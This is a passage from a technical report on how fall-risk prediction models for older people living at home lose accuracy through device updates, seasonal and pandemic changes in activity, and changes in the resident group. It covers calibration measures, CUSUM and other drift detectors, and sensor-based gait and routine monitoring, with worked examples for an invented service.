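| watchOS 8 to 9 | −9% | +4% |

The clearest result is the increase with watchOS 8, when exercise minutes, which had been stable, rose by 13 per cent, or about 5.5 minutes a day, while the watch's estimate of active calories did not change. The decrease with watchOS 7 is less certain, because people had been unusually active in the week before they upgraded and may have returned to normal. Switching to a different watch made no measurable difference on average, but that analysis pooled 97 switches between various models, so increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

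Only 10 of the 253 participants were 70 or older, and the group averaged about 49 minutes of exercise a day. Apple counts movement as exercise if it is at or above the pace of a brisk walk, which many frail residents never reach. The percentages may therefore not apply to them, but an update can still change the number recorded for the same walk.

The timing makes such a change hard to recognise. Apple releases a major version every September, and participants installed it about four weeks later on average, some much sooner than others. In a service with 200 watches, each watch would change on a single day, but the average over all residents would shift over several weeks and look like gradual drift. This would happen in autumn, when people may also be starting to move less. If a resident's exercise drops from 20 minutes to 17.6 and an update adds 13 per cent to the reading, the watch shows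 19.9 minutes, which almost hides her decline.

Staff running a service may not know about an update. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients*, a validation of a Fitbit tracker, warns that manufacturers frequently change their algorithms without notification. *Version Reporting and Assessment Approaches* notes that automatic updates can invalidate earlier accuracy tests. Storing the software version with every reading at least lets an analyst check whether a shift began with an update.

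### The pandemic in 31 homes

A public emergency can change readings in many homes at once. Serban and colleagues used sensors to record activity in the homes of 31 people in the UK with dementia or mild cognitive impairment for 498 days, from 1 December 2019 to 12 April 2021. Total activity, the daily sum of messages from motion detectors, doors and kitchen appliances, was 14 per cent higher over the rest of the study than in the first 61 days, which the researchers used as the baseline. Average time outside fell from 55 minutes to 26 in the first lockdown.

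Extra time at home probably explains only part of the increase in activity. Activity rose between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m. but not overnight. Someone who gave up all 55 minutes outside would spend only about 5 per cent more of those 18 hours indoors. The rest of the increase must have come from more movement per hour, other people being at home more, or something unrelated to the pandemic.

The first national lockdown began on 23 March 2020, but activity had already risen gradually between 10 January and 20 February. The researchers conclude that people changed their behaviour before the government told them to. An engineer who used 23 March as the change date would therefore include weeks of altered behaviour in the "before" data, and a retraining trigger tied to the announcement would have fired late.

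Part of the increase could instead be seasonal. The 61 baseline days all fell in December and January, and the analysis had no earlier year for comparison. Daylight hours were increasing between 10 January and 20 February, and the later periods included a spring and a summer. Comparing January 2021 with January 2020 would remove most of the seasonal difference, although each participant's dementia could have progressed in the meantime.

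Serban and colleagues measured behaviour, not model accuracy. The effect on a model's predictions would have depended on its features. A model that used time outside would have received about half the usual average during the lockdown and might have raised scores across the whole service. Night-time activity hardly changed, so a model that used only night-time activity would have received almost normal inputs. Either model could have been wrong about falls. People who stay at home cannot slip on an icy pavement, but they may lose strength, and the sensor data do not show which effect was larger.

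### How much activity falls in winter

Researchers have had more chances to measure seasonal drift. *Impact of Seasonality on Physical Activity* (Garriga, Sempere-Rubio and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of adults and found significant seasonal differences in 22, usually with more activity in summer than in winter. The size of the change varies considerably among older people. *Longitudinal Effects of Snow-season Activity Decline on Physical Function in Older Adults* (Tadaishi and Suzuki, 2026) was set in a town in Hokkaido, northern Japan, where the snow was more than a metre deep. *Seasonality in physical activity and walking of healthy older adults* (Kimura, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2015) studied fitter volunteers further south in Japan. *Comparison of Summer and Winter Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* (Arnardottir, Oskarsdottir and colleagues, 2017)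 used data from Iceland, and *Do weather changes influence physical activity level among older adults?* (Aspvik, Viken and colleagues, 2018) used data from Norway.

| Study | Participants | Average measure | Warmer months | Colder months | Colder as share of warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadaishi and Suzuki | Same 39 people, average age 80 | Steps a day | 3,710 | 2,575 | 69% |
| Kimura and colleagues | Same 39 people, aged 65 to 80 | Steps a day | 8,084 | 6,098 | 75% |
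| Arnardottir and colleagues | Same 138 people, average age 80 | Movement counts a day | 111,000 | 93,000 | 84% |
| Aspvik and colleagues | 588 people in warmer months, 631 others in colder months | Movement counts a minute | 597 | 556 | 93% |

The Norwegian difference may be smaller partly because the "warmer" months ran from April to October, while the other studies compared seasons that were further apart. Aspvik and colleagues also measured different people in each season. Weather explained only about 1.2 per cent of the hourly variation in their participants' activity. There could still be a larger seasonal effect, because activity changes so much during an ordinary day that even a consistent winter reduction would account for little of the hourly variation.

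The measured winter drop also depends on the choice of average. Tadaishi and Suzuki report medians, which put winter steps at 82 per cent of the summer level and moderate-to-vigorous activity at 58 per cent. With means for the same people, the figures are 69 and 66 per cent. A service that corrects for winter therefore has to use the same average for the correction as for the feature.

Some of the apparent change may come from how long people wear the device. The Hokkaido participants wore theirs for 37 fewer minutes per day in winter, a reduction of about 4 per cent. The researchers suggest that people got up later because the sun rose later. The shorter wear explains why recorded activity fell by 84 minutes while sitting rose by only 47. It explains only a small part of the drop in steps, however, because steps per hour of wear still fell to 73 per cent of the summer level.

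In *Seasonality and Objective Physical Activity and Sedentary Behaviour among Older Adults*, Martins, Masoumi and colleagues (2023) measured 169 people in Croatia, Greece, Portugal and Poland in spring and again between mid-October and December. Average sitting time rose by 30 to 58 minutes a day, depending on the country, and the uncertainty range excluded zero in all four countries. The paper nevertheless reported no significant variation in sitting or light activity. Its published tests compared the changes between groups, such as countries, so a similar increase everywhere would not count as a significant difference.

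Longer wear could account for most of that increase in sitting, because total recorded time, sitting plus activity, was 25 to 67 minutes a day higher in the later period. Spring and late autumn also differ less than summer and midwinter do. In Lisbon, the nearest city to the Portuguese participants with weather data, October is warmer on average than March or April. The study is therefore weak evidence against seasonal drift, although it suggests that two mild seasons may differ little.

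A single winter correction will not suit every feature. In Kimura and colleagues' study, participants took fewer steps in winter but walked faster when tested, at 1.306 m/s compared with 1.250 m/s in summer, and they slowed again the following summer. The test took place in a gymnasium at about 10 °C in winter and 30 °C in summer, so the difference may be smaller in a heated home. Wearables and ambient sensors can also show opposite changes. A resident who gives up her daily walk takes fewer steps, but she spends more time near the motion detectors and may set them off more often.

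A single seasonal correction does not suit every resident. In Iceland, activity changed more between seasons among the more active participants than among the less active ones. One study in Garriga and colleagues' review found no seasonal change in people aged 75 or over, but the Icelandic and Hokkaido participants averaged 80 and their activity did change. Climate can also reverse the pattern, and one study from a desert region found that activity fell in summer.

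### Separating winter from decline

The simplest seasonal adjustment is to compare each period with the same period a year earlier. Tadaishi and Suzuki tested their participants' walking between June and September in both 2023 and 2024, so winter conditions cannot directly explain why the average speed fell from about 1.13 to 1.04 m/s. But this method needs more than a year of data, and anything else that changed between the two periods, such as a watch's software, can still affect the result.

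If the data cover several years, an analyst can estimate the seasonal pattern and the long-term trend together:

reading on day t = a + b·t + c·sin(2πt/365) + d·cos(2πt/365) + daily variation

Here a is the starting level and b is the long-term change per day. The sine and cosine terms each complete one cycle a year and add up to a single smooth wave with amplitude √(c² + d²). The values of c and d also set the date of the wave's peak. With a sine term alone, the analyst would have to fix that date in advance.

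A single yearly wave may not be enough to model seasonal changes in activity. Kimura and colleagues cite an earlier Japanese study in which step counts peaked in spring or autumn, were about average in summer and were lowest in winter. Adding a second pair of sine and cosine terms, with a six-month cycle, can represent two peaks. The curve will still be too smooth if the first heavy snow suddenly stops people going out.

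With less than a year of data, a trend and a seasonal wave can look almost identical. Suppose two residents join the invented service in July. One resident's daily step count falls by only 200 over a year, but it also swings seasonally by 400 steps above and below her average. The other resident's daily count falls by 1,800 over the year, with no seasonal pattern.

| Invented average steps a day | July | October | January | April | Next July |
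|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident with a winter dip | 3,400 | 2,950 | 2,500 | 2,850 | 3,200 |
| Resident in steady decline | 3,400 | 2,950 | 2,500 | 2,050 | 1,600 |

Their averages are the same in July, October and January. In the months between, they differ by fewer than 90 steps, which ordinary daily variation would hide. In January, no calculation on these step counts alone can reliably identify the resident who needs help. The difference becomes clear in spring, after one of them has been declining for nine months. Even a full year contains only one winter, and an unusually snowy one can distort the estimates of both the trend and the wave.

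A monitoring service could adjust for the seasons in a new resident's data by using the average pattern of her neighbours. If their steps fall by a quarter in winter, the software would treat the same fall in hers as normal. This is a reasonable start, but it can hide illness in someone who rarely goes out in any season. Her steps should hardly change in January, so a drop of a quarter would be a warning sign, but the software would not flag it.

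Removing the seasonal pattern may also discard information about risk. The next summer, the people in Hokkaido whose light activity had fallen most over the winter took 9.9 seconds to stand up from a chair five times, up from 8.7 a year before. The others improved slightly, from 9.8 to 9.3 seconds. A large winter drop may weaken people's legs, but chance could also explain the result, because it was the only significant one among 15 such comparisons between groups and the group that got worse had started out faster. Until larger studies settle the question, a service can give the model both the raw and the seasonally adjusted readings, so that a large winter drop remains visible.

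## Measuring lost accuracy from recorded falls and other outcomes

A service can compare its model's risk estimates with the falls that follow to check whether the estimates are still accurate. But in a group of 200 residents, chance variation in falls can hide a real change in accuracy for months.

### Missed falls, false alarms and wrong percentages

Suppose the invented service sends an alert for every score of 20 per cent or more. At installation, all 40 slow walkers get alerts, and 12 of them fall within four weeks. The other 28 alerts count as false alarms, although a physiotherapist's visit may have kept some of those residents from falling. Another eight residents fall without having had an alert. Sensitivity is the share of fallers who had an alert beforehand, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. Alert precision is the share of alerts followed by a fall, here 12 out of 40, or 30 per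 cent.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank future fallers above other residents. Researchers usually report it as the c-statistic, or AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faller has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-faller, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed rates. *Perioperative risk scores*, a guide to surgical risk models, describes two calibration checks. The first compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. The second is the calibration slope, which is below 1 if the predictions are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close together.

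The next table applies these measures to the three changes from the start of the report and to two new ones. In the first new change, faulty sensors make ten slow walkers look fast. In the second, a slippery floor polish raises every resident's risk by a quarter.

| Invented situation | Model's expected fallers | Actual fallers | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Alert precision | c-statistic |
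|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 20 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 60% | 30% | 0.72 |
| Frailer residents move in | 30 | 30 | 6 | 56 | 80% | 30% | 0.74 |
| Slow walkers start a sedative | 20 | 30 | 8 | 18 | 73% | 55% | 0.81 |
| Handrails and night lights go in | 20 | 14 | 8 | 34 | 43% | 15% | 0.62 |
| Ten slow walkers look fast | 17.5 | 20 | 11 | 21 | 45% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Floor polish | 20 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 60% | 38% | 0.73 |

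The polish doesn't change how the residents rank by risk, so the c-statistic barely changes, but every predicted risk is now too low. In a model with finer scores, a resident with a score of 17 per cent would have a 21 per cent chance of falling. Under the service's rule she should get a visit, but the system doesn't send an alert.

The sedative's effect is easier to misread, because sensitivity, precision and the c-statistic all improve. The extra falls happen to residents who already get alerts, so the alerts appear more accurate even though the model underestimates these residents' risk. This underestimate raises the calibration slope to about 1.5. With the handrails, the slope drops to about 0.6 because the model's high scores are now too high.

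The sensor fault leaves alert precision at exactly 30 per cent, so staff who only check what happened after each alert will not notice that three more residents now fall without warning. The frailer newcomers double the number of false alarms, which may overwhelm the physiotherapists, even though the model's percentages are still correct.

Alert precision also depends heavily on how common falls are, so figures from different groups are hard to compare. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* tested a hospital fall model on a sample with five non-fallers for every faller, and 76 of the model's 187 alerts (41 per cent) were correct. Across all 59,963 admissions in the same period, the same model flagged 7,783 patients, of whom the same 76 fell, so its precision was 1 per cent even though its sensitivity was unchanged. A home service that expects the published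 precision may therefore mistake an ordinary difference in fall rates for drift.

### Measured losses in hospitals and care homes

None of the home studies described earlier reports a fall-risk model's accuracy both at installation and months later, so this section uses hospital models as a substitute.

Two studies of fall models come close to measuring accuracy lost over time. *Patient-Level Fall Risk Prediction* tested hospital models on a later group of patients than the training group and found c-statistics between 0.69 and 0.73. Only 220 of 27,201 inpatients fell within a week of admission, and the uncertainty ranges for calibration were wide. The invented service would need 11 four-week periods to record as many falls. *The risk of fall-related hospitalisations at entry into permanent residential aged care* studied a population much more like a home service's. The model's c-statistic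 for a fall-related hospital stay within 90 days was 0.71 in South Australia, where the researchers developed it, and 0.62 in New South Wales. This loss is large, but it came from a move between places and is weak evidence about the effect of time.

Research on artificial hands offers an analogy for sensors worn on the body. These hands use a model to infer the grip the wearer wants from electrical signals in the arm muscles. *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition* (Kyranou, Vijayakumar and Erden, 2018) reviews why accuracy above 90 per cent in the laboratory often does not last in daily use. Electrodes shift by up to a centimetre when people take the device off and put it on again, and muscles tire. Most of the studies in the review detected a shifted electrode by a drop in accuracy. That works in an experiment where people make a grip on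 request, because the correct answer is known at once, but the correct answer for a fall score is not known for four weeks.

The longest records come from hospitals. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes several kidney-injury models that researchers fitted to 2003 admissions at US veterans' hospitals and then tested on patients admitted up to 2012. Discrimination held steady, with a c-statistic of roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the true injury rate fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of test on seven kinds of model for death within 30 days. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on both outcomes, reports that every kind of model kept its discrimination and lost calibration,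 although random forests and neural networks lost less than regressions.

The same review gives a starker example, EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent, while the death rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent. The formula did not change, so the average prediction could rise only because patients arrived with more risk factors. The death rate fell anyway, presumably because surgery and aftercare had improved. Input shift and concept drift pushed in opposite directions, much as they did when ten residents of the invented service received walking frames.

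Lost calibration does not always lead to worse decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that c-statistics stayed stable over time and that calibration shifted in some models for delirium and sepsis, but the shift did not reduce the models' clinical usefulness. Errors matter most when they move people across the alert threshold. If everyone with a predicted risk above 20 per cent gets the same visit, a prediction of 50 per cent instead of 40 per cent does not change the decision.

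Discrimination can also worsen. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted death within two weeks for medical inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals. After one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the c-statistic fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. Among patients with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after one of the changes. Changes in measurement such as a new watch or a moved detector might likewise make a model worse at ranking risk among residents who use walking frames. A small service would struggle to detect this. If 20 of the 200 residents use frames and two of them fall in a typical period, there are too few falls to estimate a c-statistic for that group.

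More recent evidence fits the pattern in the veterans' hospitals. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems in one large organisation, none of which was retrained or adjusted during the study. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in discrimination. A home service should therefore check calibration first, because a steady c-statistic does not rule out drift. The hospital figures are a poor guide to how soon drift will occur, though, because a model in a service that replaces a quarter or half of its residents each year could drift much faster than one in a national surgical programme.

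### How long chance hides a real rise

After the floor polish, the true average rises from 20 falls per four weeks to 25. If falls are independent events, a count that averages 20 has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so a count of 25 is only 1.1 standard deviations above the old average. Even without the polish, about one period in six would have 25 falls or more.

Adding up several periods helps because a real excess grows in proportion to time, while chance variation grows only with its square root. The service expects 5 falls a week and now has 6.25. After n weeks, the average accumulated excess is 1.25n and the standard deviation is √(5n). The excess reaches z standard deviations when

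n = z² × 5 / 1.25² = 3.2z²

On average, the number of falls exceeds the model's prediction by two standard deviations after about 13 weeks, when there have been 16 more falls than predicted, and by three after about 29 weeks, when there have been 36 more. In about half of cases, it would take longer.

Pooling data from a larger group can make a change detectable much sooner. If a provider pooled ten identical services, all with the new polish, the change in the count would reach two standard deviations in nine days and three in about 20. If only one of the ten had bought the polish, however, the pooled count would mostly hide the effect.

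The expected number of fallers should be the sum of the model's scores for all residents. If it were fixed at 20, the chart would signal a problem when frailer residents moved in, even though the model had already predicted the ten extra fallers.

### The cumulative sum chart

The calculation above starts on the day the risk changes, but nobody knows that date. If the service had already been adding up differences for a year, the chance variation from those 52 weeks would still be in the total. The excess would then take 33 weeks, instead of 13, to reach two standard deviations.

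The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by going back to zero whenever the evidence points the other way:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

Here x_t is the number of falls in period t and m_t is the number the model predicted. The allowance k is usually half the rise the service wants to detect, so here it is 2.5. The chart signals when S_t exceeds a limit h. The next table uses h = 9, about two standard deviations of a single period's count.

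| Four-week period | Falls | Falls − 20 − 2.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 21 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 24 | +1.5 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 27 | +4.5 | 11.5, signal |

None of the five counts would be alarming alone, since each is less than two standard deviations above 20. By a standard approximation, these settings produce roughly one false signal every three years and take about four periods on average to detect a rise to 25. Raising h to 13 increases the time between false signals to seven or eight years but adds about six weeks to the detection delay.

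A second chart with the signs reversed, adding m_t − x_t − k, detects overestimated risk, such as after the handrails were installed. Errors can still cancel out if the model underestimates risk for slow walkers and overestimates it for everyone else. Separate charts for residents with and without alerts would reveal this, but each would include fewer falls and so take longer to detect an error.

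### DDM and ADWIN

Most published drift detectors monitor a model's error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) records each prediction as right or wrong. After t predictions, it calculates the error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/t), and it stores the values at the lowest point so far as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. Khan and Sadaoui give the same two thresholds for RDDM, a later version that discards old predictions.

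DDM can be very slow to detect drift because its average error rate includes old predictions. At installation, the invented service makes 36 errors per 200 scores (8 missed falls and 28 false alarms), a rate of 18 per cent. The handrails raise it to 21 per cent. If they are fitted after a stable year of 2,600 scores, DDM issues its warning about six four-week periods later and signals drift about 19 periods after the fitting.

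ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors, splits it into an older and a newer part, and compares their error rates. It signals drift if the difference exceeds

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m )

where n is the length of the whole window, m depends on the lengths of the two parts (1/m = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂), and δ sets the tolerance for false signals. With a year of scores in each part and δ at 0.002, the threshold is 7.9 percentage points. The handrails' three points would go undetected.

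The error rate is a poor measure for falls. The sedative lowers it from 18 to 13 per cent, the sensor fault to 16 and the polish to 17.5, so a detector that responds only to a rising error rate would miss all three. When frailer residents move in, the rate rises to 31 per cent although the model's predicted risks are still correct. A service that never sent alerts would have an error rate of only 10 per cent. The CUSUM of actual against predicted falls suits this problem better because it tests the predicted risks rather than the alerts.

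The detectors have a mixed record even on data that suit them. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into seven real data sets, so they knew when each change began, and tested 14 detectors on them. The ranges below cover four kinds of change. SEED, another window-based detector, was among the best overall.

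| Detector | Sudden drifts detected | Gradual drifts detected | Correct signals, gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 2–26% | 2–17% | 2–13% |
| DDM | 4–29% | 69–89% | 4–8% |
| ADWIN | 40–55% | 10–34% | 3–10% |
| SEED | 29–93% | 19–87% | 9–33% |

DDM's high detection rate for gradual drift means less because at least 92 per cent of its signals were false. A detector that signals often enough will usually signal at the right time by chance. CUSUM missed most changes, but it was applied here to a classifier's errors rather than to a count of falls against a prediction, so the result does not rule out the chart described above.

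The benchmark gave detectors 500 to 2,500 cases after a change was complete to detect it, depending on the data set. At 200 labels every four weeks, that is 10 to 50 weeks. Labels were also assumed to arrive immediately, and the researchers shuffled the data, which removed any seasonal patterns. Both choices make the task easier than it would be in a home service. On the other hand, the classifier kept learning from every case, so its errors could fade before a detector picked them up, whereas a fixed model would keep making them.

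Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 detection methods by the accuracy of the models after retraining, but gave no figures for false signals or delay. On data with gradual drift, the six window-based detectors led to almost the same average AUROC, 0.59 or 0.60 with the stronger of two learning methods. A small service therefore has little reason to spend long choosing among these six, and the number and quality of its fall records probably matter more.

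### Repeat falls, late reports and unwitnessed falls

The estimates of 13 and 29 weeks assume that falls are independent and promptly recorded. Suppose the 20 falls in a typical period come from only 12 people, eight who fall once and four who fall three times. Gaining or losing one frequent faller then changes the count by three, so the variance rises from 20 to 44 (8 × 1² + 4 × 3²), and the detection time rises in proportion. Counting each resident at most once per period removes this effect, but the chart then cannot show when someone who used to fall once starts falling three times.

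Many falls have no witness, and a resident who gets up unaided may not mention it. If staff learn of 60 per cent of falls, a rise in the true average from 20 to 25 appears in the records as a rise from 12 to 15. The proportional increase is the same, but it is harder to detect because fewer falls are recorded.

| Invented conditions | Weeks to two standard deviations | Weeks to three |
|---|---|---|
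| Independent falls, all recorded | 13 | 29 |
| Four residents fall three times each | 28 | 63 |
| Staff learn of 60% of independent falls | 21 | 48 |

A change in reporting is worse than steady under-reporting. If new pendants help staff learn of 75 per cent of falls instead of 60, the recorded average also rises from 12 to 15, although nobody falls more often. Staff cannot tell from the chart whether the pendants or the polish caused the rise. Recalibrating the model to the new counts might be reasonable if the aim is to predict recorded falls, but staff would be wrong to conclude that the residents had become less safe.

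Late reports can make a rise in falls look like an improvement. If a quarter of falls reach the record more than four weeks late, a period with 25 falls first shows about 19, fewer than the model predicted. The service can wait until reports are nearly complete, or compare the early count with the number it would normally have received by that date. Hospitals have the same problem. Late labels and slow documentation delayed outcome-based monitoring in Kopanitsa's four systems, and Subasri and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for a measured loss of accuracy before updating a model. Both studies therefore also used checks that need no labels.

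Some residents leave home before their four-week outcome can be recorded. For example, a resident may go into hospital on day 10 without having fallen. Recording "no fall" makes a frail person look safe, and leaving her out removes one of the people most likely to fall. It is better to count her first ten days and reduce her expected risk to match that shorter period.

A weekly telephone call to each resident, like the nurse's calls in the wildfire study, would find more falls and date them more accurately. Recorded falls would also jump in the first weeks of calls, so the service should note the date the calls began and start a new chart from that date.

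## Detecting drift from sensor data alone

Sensor readings arrive every day, but falls are rare and the outcome for each score is known only after four weeks. In four weeks, the invented service records about 20 falls and 5,600 resident-days of readings. A knocked detector or a slower walk can show up in the readings within days, whereas the extra falls after the floor polish took about 13 weeks to stand out. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) covers the same problem in wireless networks, where engineers seldom learn the correct answers once a model is in use. It proposes detectors that need no new labels and signal when an operator should retrain the model. A home service cannot retrain on that signal alone, because the change in the readings may be a real decline in someone's health.

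### Comparing two windows of readings

Most detectors of this kind compare a recent window of readings with a reference window from a period when the system worked as intended. They reduce the difference to one number, the test statistic, and signal drift when it passes a threshold. Analysts usually choose a threshold that would produce a signal in 5 per cent of comparisons if nothing had changed. Tziouvaras and colleagues note that a short window makes a detector too sensitive to noise, while a long one delays detection.

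Suppose the software keeps a resident's fastest crossing from hall to kitchen each day.

| Invented fastest daily crossings, sorted | Seconds |
|---|---|
| First week | 4.7, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.3, 5.4, 5.8 |
| Latest week | 5.2, 5.5, 5.6, 5.7, 5.9, 6.0, 6.2 |

The Mann-Whitney test compares each recent value with each reference value and counts the pairs in which the recent value is larger. With seven days in each window, there are 49 pairs, so this count, U, would average 24.5 if nothing had changed. A count of 8 or fewer, or of 41 or more, is significant at the 5 per cent level. Here U is 43, so the test signals drift.

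The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses cumulative shares instead. For every possible time x, it takes the share of each week's crossings that lasted no longer than x, and its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_first(x) − F_latest(x)|

At 5.4 seconds, the shares are 6/7 and 1/7, so D is 5/7. With windows this short, D must reach 6/7 to produce a signal, so the same data narrowly miss the threshold.

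The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can, however, detect changes that the Mann-Whitney test misses. The ORCATECH fallers' walking speeds became less variable shortly before they fell. If a resident's crossing times bunch together around an unchanged median, U stays near 24.5. D increases, but only to 4/7 even if all seven recent values lie between the third and fourth reference values, so detecting this pattern takes more than a week of data.

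Both tests assume the days are independent. A resident with a four-day cold has four slow days from one cause, so the true rate of false signals is usually higher than the rate the threshold was set to give.

### Testing several features together

Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features relate to one another. Suppose a resident used to spend the most time in the kitchen on the days when she walked most, and now spends the least time there on those days. Her step counts and kitchen time may each have the same distribution as before.

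A classifier two-sample test can detect a change in the sensor data. The analyst labels each day in the reference window "old" and each day in the recent window "new", trains a classifier on some of the days to tell them apart, and tests it on the others. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its c-statistic is about 0.5. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) used logistic regression as the classifier and a c-statistic of 0.6 as the threshold. Logistic regression in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it would miss a change in how features combine if each feature's own distribution stayed the same. A classifier built from decision trees could find such a change.

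Oda (2026) warns in *What Changed?* against including features that increase with time. A count of days since installation would separate any two windows perfectly, even in a home where nothing else had changed. The method also needs many more than seven days in each window, so it suits a comparison across the whole service better than a weekly check on one resident.

### Gait drift in four simulated flats

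Vicini and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test in a detector that doesn't need a floor plan of the home. The software records the time between consecutive messages from two different sensors, counting hall to kitchen and kitchen to hall as the same pair. It discards the very short and very long times, then keeps one low percentile of the remaining times for each pair each day. For each pair, it tests the latest seven daily values against the first seven at the 5 per cent significance level. If at least half of the pairs differ significantly, the system reports gait drift for that day.

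The vote gives some protection against a moved sensor. In a home with n sensors, each belongs to n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, a share of 2/n. Moving one of five sensors therefore affects 40 per cent of the pairs and cannot trigger a report by itself, but moving one of four affects half, which is enough. Real homes will differ from this calculation because residents never walk directly between some pairs of sensors.

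The researchers simulated four studio flats and nine walking speeds from 0.4 to 1.2 m/s. They compared their detector with an existing method and gave that method the true length of each walking path. Here, precision is the share of reported days that came after the resident slowed down, and recall is the share of days after the slowdown that the system reported. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

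| Average over flats and speed changes | Without floor plan | With floor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The difference in F1 is too small to show that either method is better, since the scores varied widely between flats and speed changes (standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.20). The difference in precision is larger, but a detector has few occasions to make a false report when the simulated resident walks at constant speed and has no visitors. Average F1 was 0.91 for the largest speed change and 0.55 for the smallest, a 0.1 m/s drop in walking speed. Clinicians regard a drop of that size as important, and the method with the floor plan performed better at detecting it.

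The method without a floor plan was also often slower to respond. Some of that delay is unavoidable with weekly windows. If a resident suddenly slows so much that every new crossing takes longer than any in the first week, each slow day adds about 3.5 to the expected U of 24.5, so U takes about five slow days to reach 41.

The simulation included only sudden slowing by a single occupant, so it gives no evidence about a decline over months or about a home with two residents. Using the first week as a fixed reference is another weakness, because the reference is misleading if the resident was ill that week.

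### Crossing times and daily routines in real homes

Baldewijns and colleagues used a control chart, which updates a running figure every day, to monitor crossing times. They tried two forms of CUSUM and an exponentially weighted moving average, and the moving average performed best:

z_i = 0.18·x_i + 0.82·z_{i−1}

Here x_i is the median crossing time on day i. Today's median has a weight of 18 per cent in z, and the median from a week ago has less than 5 per cent. The system alerts a healthcare worker when z stays outside its limits for at least two consecutive days. The limits are no more than 0.63 standard deviations from the resident's baseline average, and are closer on days with several crossings.

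In simulations, the chart detected every four-week transition between a stable and an unstable gait, on average 9.65 days after it began. It detected most sudden changes in about two days. But these changes were very large, since the simulation settings imply that a typical crossing takes 4.5 seconds with a stable gait and 8.1 seconds with an unstable one, about 80 per cent longer. A resident who slows from 0.8 to 0.7 m/s takes only 14 per cent longer. When the researchers changed only the variability of the crossing times, the chart detected between a quarter and a half of the changes.

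The real data came from four homes. One participant had a stroke, and the chart produced two alerts as the crossing times lengthened. It also produced two alerts for another participant after three slower days, though that person was reportedly in good health. Four people are too few to estimate how often such alerts would be false.

Researchers at the University of Oldenburg in Germany monitored daily routines instead of walking. They put motion, door and electricity sensors in the flats of 20 frail or pre-frail people, aged about 85 on average, in a study that lasted ten months. For each sensor, the software calculated the share of the day's messages that fell in each hour, P(h), and compared it with the average share over the first seven days, Q(h), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

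divergence = Σ P(h) · ln(P(h)/Q(h)), summed over the 24 hours

The divergence is zero if the two patterns match and grows as they become more different. The software averaged it over sensors and rooms to get one number per day. A neural network estimated how much that number normally varied, and the software classed a day as abnormal if its number was too far from the average.

On artificial data with sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift, the method's F1 score ranged from 0.91 to 1.0. In the real flats, with a limit of one standard deviation, it flagged the days when participants were seriously ill, including days when they had a bladder infection or gastroenteritis. One participant had no normal days after starting chemotherapy. Another had 11 abnormal days after injuring an ankle in a fall, before normal days returned.

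The method also flagged days with visitors, five days when relatives borrowed a flat, and every day between a motion sensor falling off and its repair. The participants' diaries were too unreliable for the researchers to calculate a false-alarm rate. If ordinary days followed a normal distribution, about one in six would lie more than one standard deviation above the average. At that rate, a service with 200 healthy residents would flag about 32 of them a day, which makes the method's detection of the illnesses less impressive.

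If a resident becomes half as active at every hour of the day, the hourly shares stay the same and the divergence is zero. For the same reason, the method is insensitive to a replacement detector that sends half as many messages.

### Separating harmless signal changes from clinical ones

A wearable's signal can change because its strap is loose or because the wearer's heart rhythm is abnormal. Adewumi, Oladunni and colleagues (2026), in *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals*, tried to tell these cases apart by measuring the heartbeat in two ways, with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records electrical activity, and with an optical pulse sensor.

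For each signal, the system measures how much the signal's energy has changed and how far the model's internal representation of it has moved. It treats the change as harmless if the representation has moved no further than the change in energy would explain, and not far enough to alter the model's prediction. The system keeps its earlier prediction if both signals pass this test and updates it if both fail. If only one passes, the system uses the patient's breathing to decide, or marks the case as uncertain if the breathing signal is not good enough.

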